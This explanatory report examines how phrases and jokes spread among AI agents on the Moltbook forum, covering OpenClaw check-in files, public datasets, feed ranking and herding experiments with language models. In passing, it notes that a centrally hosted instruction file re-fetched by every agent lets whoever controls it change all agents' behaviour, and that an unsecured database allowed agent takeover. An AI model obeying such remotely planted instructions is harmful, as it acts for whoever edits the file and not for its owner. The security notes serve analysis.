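# How themes and memes spread among AI agents that read and post on forums

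## What is an agent forum, and what counts as a theme spreading on one?

An agent forum is a website whose operators intend AI agents, not people, to post, comment and vote. An AI agent here is a program that lets a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) decide what to do next, then uses software tools to do it, such as sending an email, running a search or publishing a post. Nearly all the field research on agent forums concerns one site, Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Within days, many accounts there had posted the same phrases, jokes and worries. The agents may have picked these up from each other, or they may have produced them independently because they ran on the same models or followed the same instructions. The resulting posts can look identical in either case.

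### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after directing an AI assistant to write its code. (Some papers give 27 January, the date of the earliest posts in the public datasets.) *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes a site that works like Reddit, but with AI agents as its users instead of people. An agent posts in a submolt, a community with a stated topic. Other agents vote the post up or down, comment on it, and reply to each other's comments. Votes affect an account's running score, called karma, and help decide how high a post ranks in the feed. Agents can also follow each other, subscribe to submolts and create new ones. They do all this through the site's API, an interface for programs, so an agent can post without opening the web page. People are allowed to watch but not post, though the site does not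 reliably enforce this rule.

Activity is very lopsided. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts and found 63% of them in a single submolt, m/general, one of five that every new agent joins by default. The busiest 1% of agents wrote almost a third of the posts, and 29% of agents posted exactly once. A phrase that appears in m/general is already where most agents are, so the number of submolts it has reached is a poor measure of how widely it has spread.

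At the end of January it emerged that an unsecured database let anyone take over any agent on Moltbook. The site went offline while its operators fixed the flaw and reset every agent's login key, so a dip in posting around then doesn't show that agents had lost interest in anything. Meta bought the site on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the team into its Superintelligence Labs division.

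By then the initial surge in activity had ended. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. In early October 2026 Moltbook was still running, with roughly 10,000 new posts a day but only a few tens of new active agents. The number of registered accounts, which the site gave as 2.9 million in June, is close to useless for studying spread because only about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented by October. A security firm also found in February that some 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts then registered.

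### How an OpenClaw agent is put together

The typical Moltbook agent runs on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer and does errands requested through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Steinberger called the software Clawdbot until 27 January 2026 and Moltbot for the next three days. These names and the forum's name share a lobster pun, so lobster jokes can appear on Moltbook without agents copying them from one another. De Marzo and colleagues treat every agent in their data as an OpenClaw agent. That is probably too strong, because *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that registering takes a single API call with no authentication, which any script can make.

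The language model that generates an agent's text is called its base model, and the owner picks it in a settings file. OpenClaw also lets owners assign a different, cheaper model to the agent's timed check-ins. The agent's forum posts then come from a different model than the one its owner chats with, which makes it harder to link posts to models.

An OpenClaw agent has a folder of plain text files that tell the model how to behave. According to the documentation page *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md sets the persona and tone, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, USER.md describes the owner, and IDENTITY.md gives the agent its name and "vibe". At the start of a session, OpenClaw copies these files into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The setup command creates a default version of any missing file, so two owners who never changed their settings can end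 up with agents whose personalities are described in exactly the same words.

The owner of an OpenClaw agent connects it to Moltbook by installing a skill, which is a text file that explains how to do a particular task. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) to go through a checklist, which can include visiting the forum.

Memory matters most for whether a theme spreads, and accounts of it differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, an agent keeps a long-term file, MEMORY.md, and a dated file of notes for each day, and "the model only remembers what gets saved to disk". Both descriptions are accurate for the model itself, which retains nothing, but the agent as a whole can retain a good deal. An agent can repeat on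 Thursday a phrase it read on Monday if it saved the phrase to a file, if the same session is still open, or if it reads the phrase again on the forum. The current version of OpenClaw filters untrusted material out of long-term memory, which should block much of what strangers post. The agents of January 2026 ran older software and may not have had that filter.

### Theme, template, cascade, and three explanations

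A *theme* is a recurring subject, phrase, joke or format that a reader can recognise in posts by different agents. In an invented example, an agent called Pilchard posts that its memory file is like a fridge door covered in notes from somebody who has moved out. Over the next few days, other agents make the same comparison in their own words, so it becomes a theme. If only Pilchard had made it, even fifty times, it would be Pilchard's habit rather than a theme.

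Then dozens of posts appear with the title "What is on your fridge door today?". This title is a *template*, a theme with nearly fixed wording. Templates are much easier to count than the loose version of the joke, because a plain text search finds them.

Suppose three agents post about fridge doors on Monday, forty on Tuesday and six hundred on Wednesday. This is a *cascade*, a rapid rise in the number of agents posting one theme. The term applies whatever caused the rise.

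One explanation is *contagion*, meaning that the six hundred agents posted about fridge doors because they had read other agents' posts about them. Without those earlier posts, most of the six hundred would have written about something else. Another is a *common cause*, which could be a model, an instruction or an outside event that the agents share. OpenClaw agents have memory files made of notes. If many of these agents run on one model, and that model tends to compare a pile of notes to a fridge door, six hundred agents can make the same joke without reading each other's posts.

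The remaining explanation is selection, in which a group becomes more alike because of who joins, stays and leaves. Suppose somebody founds a submolt called m/fridgedoor. Agents that make the fridge-door joke join and keep posting, while agents that never make it leave. The share of fridge-door posts there rises from a tenth to nearly all, even though no agent has changed what it writes.

Real cases will often be mixtures. A joke can start as a quirk of one model and then catch on among agents running others.

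Researchers have proposed or tested half a dozen concrete routes to a shared theme:

- Shared instructions: the forum or the software gives many agents the same text to follow, and their posts come out alike.
- Ranking: the feed puts a few popular posts in front of everybody, so many agents react to the same material.
- Imitation: an agent sees a post doing well and writes something like it.
- Human seeding: a person plants a theme, either in one post that agents then take up or through many accounts at once.
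- Shared models: agents with the same base model produce the same idea from similar prompts.
- Selection: agents with one kind of interest arrive or stay while the others leave.

Agents may post the same theme because of a common cause, such as shared instructions or a shared model, or because they imitate one another, which is contagion. Ranking mostly affects contagion by determining which posts agents see and can imitate. Human seeding is a common cause when one person posts a slogan through fifty accounts, but it starts a contagion when other people's agents copy a single planted post.

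### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A researcher needs software to follow the fridge-door joke through a million posts, and the simple way is to search for words. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of recurring terms on Moltbook, counts the posts and comments that contain a given string of letters. Anyone can check such a count, but a search for "fridge" misses "refrigerator".

Most studies therefore rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model assigns to a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Imagine lists of only three numbers, for three posts:

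- "My memory file is a fridge door covered in notes": a = (4, 3, 0)
- "I live off sticky notes a stranger left on the refrigerator": b = (3, 4, 0)
- "Minting 100 tokens tonight, who else is in?": c = (0, 3, 4)

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. Multiply them position by position, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

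For the two fridge posts, the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24. Each list has length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so the similarity is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. For the first fridge post and the token post, the top line is 9 and the similarity is 0.36. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, 0 means they have no relation, and scores can be negative. The two fridge posts are near neighbours even though "notes" is almost the only word they share.

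Similarity scores depend on the embedding model, and researchers have to choose the cut-off above which two posts count as one theme. Posts on one forum also tend to share a tone, so even unrelated pairs can score well above zero. Ayan therefore compared each comment's similarity to the post above it with the similarity of random pairs, and found that comments engage with their posts more than chance would predict. Even a score of 0.96 doesn't show whether one agent copied another or the two wrote similar posts by coincidence.

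Embeddings also let researchers sort posts into groups without choosing the subjects beforehand. Ayan did this with 815,779 conversational posts and got 300 topics. AI tools and agent coordination made up 29% of the discussion, and consciousness and identity made up 7%. These topics are much broader than themes in the sense used here, because agents can talk about consciousness for months without any particular phrase spreading among them.

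### The public datasets and their gaps

Several teams have crawled Moltbook through its API and published the results. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collector that has requested the site's newest posts every two minutes. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of agents' social behaviour, merges public crawls that cover different dates. All the crawls in the table begin at or near Moltbook's launch.

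| Used by | Ends | Posts | Comments | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autoreflection* | 8 February | 290,251 | 1.8 million | Misses posts by at least one agent |
| *MoltNet* | 28 February | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | Uneven coverage by date |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | Deep threads often incomplete |
| Ayan | 29 March | 2.19 million | 11.2 million | 7% of posts, 21% of comments |
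| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | 2.62 million | 1.2 million | Most of 9 February, most comments |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | About 15% of new posts from June on |

Each of these crawls is partial, and their end dates only partly explain the differences between them. Half of Ayan's posts, about 1.1 million, date from before roughly 12 February, which is more than *MoltNet* has for the whole period to the end of the month. Merging crawls only partly solves this. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of how agents comment, combined three crawls totalling about 1.17 million posts and ended up with 800,730.

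*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.9 million posts on Moltbook by 17 February, which is hard to believe because Moltbook's own total at the end of March was under 2.4 million. Repeated copies of the same posts could explain the difference. The paper's findings rest on comment threads in a handful of submolts, so they may be little affected, but the 7.9 million figure is too unreliable to use as a denominator.

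The date of peak posting also differs between datasets. In Ayan's data, posting peaks on 9 February, at 371,221 posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report the surge on 11 and 12 February, at 148,897 posts a day. Gautam and colleagues estimate that their collector caught fewer than one in ten of the posts from 9 February. A theme that spread rapidly that day could appear as a large spike in one dataset and hardly show up in another.

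Ayan classes 96% of the posts made on 9 February, and 63% of posts overall, as transactional rather than conversational. These are mostly short, templated, machine-readable commands that claim units of a crypto token under a scheme called MBC-20. The percentages a study reports depend on whether it includes these posts. A theme with 100,000 conversational posts would make up 4.6% of all the posts Ayan collected, but 12.3% of the conversational ones.

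Comment data is less complete than post data. The archive that Gautam and colleagues maintain has at least one comment for only 24% of the posts that received any. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of their stored comments were on 33,578 posts flooded by spam bots, and they excluded those posts.

The archive's most serious gap for studying spread is that it does not record which posts an agent fetched before writing its own. Its tables cover agents, posts, comments, submolts, hourly totals and word counts, and better crawling of posts and comments would not fill the gap. Contagion by definition depends on what an agent had read, so researchers using these data have to infer that from the timing, wording and feed position of posts.

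## How do scheduled check-ins and shared instruction files shape what agents post?

Moltbook's instruction files list what an agent should fetch, in what order and how often, so they give a fair idea of what agents read before they post.

### One check-in, step by step

HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist on the owner's computer, and heartbeat.md is a separate checklist on Moltbook's server.

OpenClaw starts a check-in by sending the model a standard prompt on a timer. Moltbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a page of OpenClaw documentation from 6 January, gives the default wording. The model should read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human during (user local) day time".

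The agent then opens HEARTBEAT.md. If it has the Moltbook skill, this file should contain an entry about the forum, because skill.md includes an instruction to add one. Willison (2026) quoted the original entry in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the launch. Under that entry, the agent should fetch heartbeat.md, follow it and note the time if at least four hours have passed since its last Moltbook check. An agent that wakes every half hour therefore skips the forum on seven of every eight wake-ups. When nothing needs attention, the agent replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw hides from the owner, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

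Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary, lists the steps in an early version of heartbeat.md. The agent checks once a day whether the skill has a new version, confirms that its owner has claimed the account, and looks at its direct messages. It then reads the feed and considers posting, especially if 24 hours have passed since its last post. After that, it explores, upvotes, comments and follows. It contacts its owner only in special cases, such as a request for a private conversation.

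The posts an agent sees depend on the feed it requests. ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a copy of an early skill.md in a public directory of OpenClaw skills, suggests fetching the ten newest posts at a check-in. Its general example for reading posts fetches 25 from the hot feed instead.

Those posts are still in the model's prompt when it decides what to write. In a public log on ChatBotKit, a platform for building agents, an agent noted that posts by an account called Hazel_OC dominated the hot feed, and it decided to write about personality drift, a topic "that's clearly resonating". The checklist prompted the agent to read and post, but the agent took its theme from the feed. This is only one log, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

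Each agent downloads heartbeat.md again at every Moltbook check, so whoever controls the file can change what all of them do. Willison worried about this as a security risk, and ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious partly because of it. One edit can also spread a theme by putting the same sentence into thousands of prompts within hours. Agents may then repeat it without having read each other's posts.

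### From six check-ins a day to 48

In early February Moltbook shortened the interval from four hours to 30 minutes, and a later copy of skill.md on ClawHub has the new wording. For an agent that follows the instructions exactly, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | Every 4 hours | Every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check-ins a day | 6 | 48 |
| Posts fetched a day, 10 at a time | 60 | 480 |
| Posts fetched a day, 25 at a time | 150 | 1,200 |
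| Average wait before an agent next looks | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Agents that check in within half an hour of a new post | 1 in 8 | All |

Suppose a theme appears in one of every 500 new posts. An agent that reads n posts has a 1 − (499/500)ⁿ chance of seeing the theme at least once, which is 11% for 60 posts and 62% for 480. A shorter check-in interval also gives agents more chances to pass a theme on, since Moltbook allows one post every 30 minutes and an agent could in principle post at every check-in.

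These are upper limits. Some agents wake only once an hour, and owners can restrict the timer to certain hours of the day. An agent that requests the hot feed 48 times will also see many posts more than once, so the number of different posts it reads grows less than eightfold.

Which feed an agent reads matters at least as much as how often it checks. By 31 January, agents were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), an analysis of Moltbook's first two weeks. That is about 30 a minute, so the ten newest posts cover roughly 20 seconds. Two agents that check the newest posts a minute apart will usually see none of the same ones. They are much more likely to see the same posts if they both request the hot feed.

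Personal feeds don't necessarily show agents different posts either. A personal feed contains posts from the submolts an agent subscribes to and the agents it follows. Under the early skill.md, following another agent "should be RARE", and all new agents start with the same five submolts, so many personal feeds probably looked alike.

A fixed interval could also produce similar posts if all the timers fired together. If 24,000 agents woke at the same moment, they would all write without having seen each other's new posts, so any theme they shared would have to come from an earlier source. If their wake times were spread evenly, 100 would start each minute with a four-hour interval and 800 with a half-hour one. Some would still write at the same time, but most could read what earlier agents had posted.

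In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) looked for such synchrony in Moltbook's first week, when the check-in interval was still four hours. The method in effect places each event on a clock whose hand goes round once every four hours and measures how tightly the events cluster. The measure, r, is 0 if the events balance out around the clock and 1 if they all fall at the same point. Eziz found an r of 0.0308, which is nearly even. A statistical test rejected a perfectly even spread, but with this much data it would do so even for trivial differences. A separate search for repeating cycles found no dominant four-hour rhythm.

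Individual agents may still have had routines, since agents with four-hour timers that started at different moments would produce the same result. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network study of Moltbook, found that each of the 20 most active agents concentrated its activity in particular hours, in several cases within a window of two to six hours. Their daily profiles overlapped only partly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40.

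The busiest accounts may not have followed the check-in loop. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 100 highly active agents and found median gaps of under four minutes between actions, far shorter than either version of the instructions would produce. Many of these accounts were probably scripts. The loop may therefore describe ordinary OpenClaw agents well but explain little about the accounts that produced the most text.

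### Six changes to the instructions

The change of interval was one of several edits that Moltbook made while researchers were collecting data. Zerhoudi and colleagues obtained 41 snapshots of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The snapshots date from 30 January to 5 March, with 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. The team found six changes between successive versions and compared activity in the seven days before and after each one, though it had only four days after the last.

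| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-in interval cut from 4 hours to 30 minutes | Median time to first comment: 36 to 51 seconds. Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new submolt | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
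| 14 February | No crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts a day: 12,176 to 31,629. Spam share: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat.md | Posts a day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

The March redesign replaced an eight-step checklist with four steps built around a single summary page. It made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the first priority. The new file also included the lines "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" and "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

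From these comparisons, Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps change what agents do, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step. This is plausible because agents work through the checklist at each check-in. But the before-and-after figures are weak evidence for it. Moltbook changed the files for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and most of the seven-day windows contain other large events.

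Several other events happened around the change of interval on 5 February. The security outage fell in the week before. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper are nearly 68 hours apart. On 5 February, four accounts that Li attributes to a coordinated bot farm posted about 118,000 comments, then almost stopped. The limits on new agents took effect three days later, and a flood of templated crypto-token posts peaked in the same week.

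The token posts alone could account for the fall in the share of posts with a comment. If 90 of 100 ordinary posts get a comment both before and after the change, adding 181 token posts that nobody answers lowers the share from 90% to 32% (90 of 281). Such a mixture is plausible because transactional posts swamped the site on 9 February in Ayan's data. Very short posts also attract few comments. Over the whole period, only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got any engagement.

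The median wait for a new post's first comment rose by about 40%, although it should have fallen if agents checked in eight times as often and nothing else changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that posts multiplied faster than agents could comment on them, but they also claim in their discussion that agents responded faster.

It is also unclear how many agents adopted the new interval. The four-hour rule was in HEARTBEAT.md on each owner's computer, so editing a file on Moltbook's server didn't change that copy. An existing agent had to notice the new version of the skill and rewrite its own entry.

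The figures for new agents' first-day activity don't fit the limits introduced on 8 February, so they aren't clear evidence that the limits worked. New agents could make 20 comments on their first day, but if actions means posts plus comments, the average fell from about 29 comments to 0.4. A limit of 20 can't explain why agents that would have made five comments made none. New agents also averaged 3.57 first-day posts after the change, so some must have exceeded the limit of three. The number of new agents in the window nearly tripled, to 68,629, and many of them may have been token bots that never commented. Comments also fell across the whole site in the same data, from a peak of 2.2 million in a day between 4 and 6 February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

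The crypto rule has a similar problem. Crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Those percentages imply that other posts there fell by about 79%, from roughly 35,000 a day to 7,500. The rule didn't apply to those posts, so most of the drop in crypto posts was probably part of a general decline.

The March redesign came four days after another change, which was followed by a surge in posting, so the "before" figure of 33,868 posts a day reflects that surge. The 17,616 posts a day after the redesign were 45% more than the 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February. The before-and-after comparison also splits the data at 5 March, when the new file was first archived, so some "before" days may have come after the redesign.

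The March data test the claim about explicit steps more directly, and the early results don't support it. The new checklist made replying on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, while the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues report as a 10.7% increase. Four days may be too short for a new checklist to show its effect, as they acknowledge for replies.

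It is also unclear whether the earlier checklist included upvoting. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of upvoting to its absence from the steps before March, but Glama's summary of the early version includes it. Posts in the dataset did receive 3.16 million upvotes, but upvotes on comments were rare.

The division between hard limits and soft advice is also blurry. Moltbook's server rejects a second post within 30 minutes, so an agent can't break that limit however it interprets the instructions. Agents could ignore the crypto rule in skill.md and the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" in heartbeat.md, but Zerhoudi and colleagues count both among the constraints that worked.

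A small experiment shows more clearly how much a shared checklist determines what agents post. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All 13 had the same checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. The team varied the personality file, the base model or the operating rules while trying to keep the rest constant.

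The agents wrote differently from one another. One whose personality file called for rare, confident statements averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one with an explanatory personality averaged 261. An argumentative agent used the study's markers of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. The study had only one agent per condition, and the prompt for the personality group told each agent to engage according to its personality file, which probably widened the differences. Wilson and colleagues also measured length, style and choice of submolt rather than shared themes. Still, agents that follow a common checklist can clearly sound very different.

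### Themes that came from the files

Some themes match the instruction files so closely that the files are their likely source. The best known is "my human", the phrase many agents use for their owners. Li found it in 17.2% of posts before the outage and classed it as platform-suggested, because Moltbook's instructions prompted agents to share something they had helped "your human" with.

OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt already contained "your human" on 6 January, three weeks before Moltbook opened. An agent that kept the default prompt read the phrase at every heartbeat, even when it didn't visit Moltbook. It may also have read "my human" in other agents' posts, so contagion could have made the phrase more common. Because the same words appeared in the software, the forum's instructions and the feed, counting posts can't separate these influences.

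After the outage, the phrase's share fell to 4.4%. Li attributes this to a temporary disruption of the platform's suggestions, but that is hard to reconcile with the later skill.md, which still refers to "your human". A change in who was posting, and about what, seems at least as likely an explanation. In Li's comparison of the days before and after the outage, casual social posts fell by 60% and promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total.

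Li also looked for posts that followed three suggested topics:

- Life as an agent: 3,110 posts, or 1.37% of the total
- Asking for advice on a tricky problem: 1,720 posts, or 0.76%
- Something the agent had helped its human with: 755 posts, or 0.33%

Posts containing phrases such as "agent life", "need advice", "helped my human" and "stuck on" make up 2.46% of 226,938 posts. This is only a rough estimate of the suggestions' influence, because an agent could follow a suggestion in other words and not be counted, or use one of these phrases without having seen any suggestion.

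The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes and 23.45 comments, compared with 7.74 upvotes and 16.86 comments for the rest. Li's classification marked 52.5% of the other posts as promotional, but only 16.6% of the matching ones. The comparison is therefore partly between conversation and advertising, and it doesn't show that following a suggestion earned an agent five times the votes. A few very popular posts can also raise an average sharply when most posts get almost no votes.

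Li reports that the matching posts also sounded more natural, scoring 4.71 out of 5 against 3.53. This result deserves less weight because Li describes a language model scoring every post in the paper's methods, but reports in the limitations section that model-based analysis covered 0% of the extended dataset.

Example code can give agents a template even more directly than a suggested topic can. The sample post in skill.md has the title "Hello Moltbook!" and the text "My first post!". Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, describe a steady stream of introductions on 1 and 2 February, with titles such as "Hello Moltbook!" and "Fresh shell, who dis?". The first title matches the sample exactly, and a new agent could have copied it without reading any other agent's post. The second doesn't appear in the early skill.md, and may instead be a lobster joke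 that agents invented separately or picked up from the feed.

Agents also post about the check-ins themselves. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026), a study of technical discussion on Moltbook, includes a sample post in which an agent announces its first automated heartbeat from a Pi, a small, cheap computer. OpenClaw provides these scheduled check-ins and calls them heartbeats, which is why agents post about them and use that word.

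The same example code may have influenced where agents posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that every posting example in all 41 snapshots used "general" as the submolt, and m/general received 63.4% of the posts in their data. Token posts inflate that share, since they made up 64.1% of the posts there. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that m/general's share would drop to about 23% without token posts, but they seem to have left those posts in the site-wide total. Removing them from both counts gives about 38%, which is still a large share for one of 5,400 submolts.

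The example code doesn't fully explain even that, because new agents also join m/general automatically. The default also affected some agents more than others. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 posted only in m/general for the whole week. With the same checklist, the agent on Claude Opus 4.7 used five submolts, the one on Qwen 3.6 Plus used six, and the default agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash used eight.

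## Do upvotes, karma and the hot feed amplify themes?

Votes can lift a post to the top of the hot feed, where its theme could reach thousands of agents that would have missed it among the newest posts. How much this mattered on Moltbook depends partly on the ranking formula and partly on whether agents read the top of the feed.

### How a hot feed ranks posts

Reddit published the formula it used for its own hot list:

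hot = log10(score) + t / 45,000

The score is upvotes minus downvotes, and t is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date. The logarithm goes up by 1 each time the score grows tenfold, and 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, so a post ranks level with one posted 12.5 hours later that has a tenth of its score.

Suppose Pilchard posts its fridge-door joke at 8:00 and reaches a score of 100. At 14:00 an agent called Sprat posts about backups. If t starts at 8:00, the sums are:

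| Post | Posted | Score | log10(score) | t / 45,000 | Hot value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilchard's | 8:00 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Sprat's | 14:00 | 20 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
| Sprat's, later that day | 14:00 | 34 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 2.01 |
| Another agent's | 8:00 the next day | 2 | 0.30 | 1.92 | 2.22 |

Sprat's post needs 34 votes to rank above Pilchard's, which has 100. By the next morning, a new post needs only two votes to do the same. The hot value of Pilchard's post never falls, but newer posts start with higher values.

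Under the formula, going from 1 vote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so a few early votes can matter a great deal.

It is unclear whether Moltbook ranked posts this way. The documentation for its public API code lists four ways to sort posts (hot, new, top and rising) but gives no formula. According to *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security group Zenity Labs, the public code refers to a Reddit-style formula, but the live site didn't behave as if it used one. Some posts stayed near the top of the hot feed for more than 17 days, and the hot lists of other submolts were similarly stuck.

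Reddit's formula can't produce that. Seventeen days is almost 33 periods of 12.5 hours, so a post that old would need more than 10³² times the score of a new one to rank equally. The most upvoted post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 7,858 upvotes. Under the formula, a post with a single vote would outrank it if submitted about 49 hours later.

Lemmy (2023), an open-source alternative to Reddit, gives age even more weight. Its ranking function divides the logarithm of (score + 2) by (age in hours + 2)^1.8, and returns zero after a week. A ten-hour-old post with 1,000 votes ranks below a brand-new post with none, but Reddit's formula would put the older post well ahead.

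Either the live site ran different code from the public version, or its ranking was broken. The posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues crawled include a hot_score field, so a researcher could probably work out the live formula by comparing that score with each post's votes and age.

A stuck hot feed changes which themes votes can amplify. Agents that request it keep rereading the same few posts, which gives the themes in those posts a large advantage and leaves new themes almost no chance of appearing there. The feed would help explain why agents kept returning to an old subject, but not why a new one took off.

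### How votes could feed on themselves

With a working hot feed, a few early votes would move Pilchard's post up the list. More agents would then read it, and some would upvote it, keeping it up for longer. Some readers would also write fridge-door posts of their own, and a few of those would get early votes too.

An upvote can move a post to where more agents will read it, and the higher displayed count can make each reader more likely to upvote it. Position alone can create a feedback loop, because a post with more readers can collect more votes even if those readers ignore the count.

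Two experiments on people show that both effects are real. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 participants listen to and download the same 48 unfamiliar songs on a website. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight, participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw no counts.

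The team ran this design twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a random grid, with download counts shown in the eight influence worlds. The second time, those worlds listed the songs in order of downloads. Visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, since different songs became hits in different worlds. The ordered list strengthened both effects. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Later analyses found that good songs tended to recover as downloads accumulated.

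In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) spent five months randomly giving new comments on a social news site one upvote, one downvote or no vote, across about 101,000 comments. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote and raised final scores by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

Because chance determined which counts people saw, these results show influence and not just shared taste. No one has run an equivalent experiment on Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* notes that the site's API gives only vote totals, so researchers can't see who voted.

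### The same experiments with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the song experiment with 168,480 agents on 13 models. They used an AI music generator to write 48 new songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with a taste in music. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

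Each model had one world without counts, eight with counts beside randomly ordered titles, and eight with the titles ranked by count. Comparing the two sets of eight shows how much ranking adds to the effect of displaying counts.

Counts alone caused herding in every model. The team measured how far the recommendations in each world differed from those of agents who saw no counts. With randomly ordered titles, the average difference was about nine times that of the human participants in 2006. Ranking the titles increased it by 65% on average in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. For all 13 models, when titles were ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did.

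The comparison with people is loose, since people heard the music and chose what to download. The gap also varied greatly between models. With ranked titles, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the gap for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was more than eight times as large.

The task also probably exaggerates the effect compared with reading a forum. Each agent had to choose four songs out of 48, so choosing one song meant leaving out another. A Moltbook agent that fetches 25 posts gets all 25 in its prompt and can upvote any number of them, so a post's position in the list should matter less than whether it is in the list.

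*Bias Cascade* (2026) ran a small test of whether a comment's starting score affects how language models vote on it. Twelve language-model readers voted in turn on a comment proposing longer library hours during exams. All 12 upvoted it whether it started at 0, +1 or −1, so it finished on 12, 13 and 11 respectively. The starting vote had no effect on the readers, but a starting upvote couldn't have increased the number of upvotes, because every reader upvoted the comment even when it started at 0. A comment that was easier to disagree with might have given a different result.

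Zerhoudi and colleagues found no upvotes on 53.9% of Moltbook posts, but many of those posts may have had no readers. In data from De Marzo and colleagues, 86% of posts with at least one comment also had an upvote. If agents usually upvote what they engage with, a post's score mostly reflects how many agents came across it, and a higher place in the feed would bring more votes almost automatically.

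### Signs of amplification on Moltbook

Upvotes on Moltbook are very concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* found that upvotes in the forum's first 12 days had a Gini coefficient of 0.992, compared with 0.601 for posting. The coefficient is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes over a longer period.

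A feedback loop would produce this, but so would other things. If 53.9% of posts have no upvotes, the Gini across posts is at least 0.539, even if all the remaining posts have the same score. Very unequal attention doesn't require voting either. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reproduced it for agents on a public wiki with a simple model in which agents copy whatever is on display.

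*Let There Be Claws* also found that accounts that joined early had collected far more upvotes, and suggested that having upvotes helped an account get more. But the figures don't correct for time on the site. An account that joined on the first day had more time to collect upvotes than one that joined on the tenth, so it would be ahead even if both gained upvotes at the same constant rate.

Posts with more upvotes also tend to have more comments, which is a more direct sign of amplification. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.317 between upvotes and comments, compared with only 0.063 between upvotes and word count. They attribute the first correlation to a visibility loop in which early upvotes move a post up the feed, which brings comments and then more upvotes.

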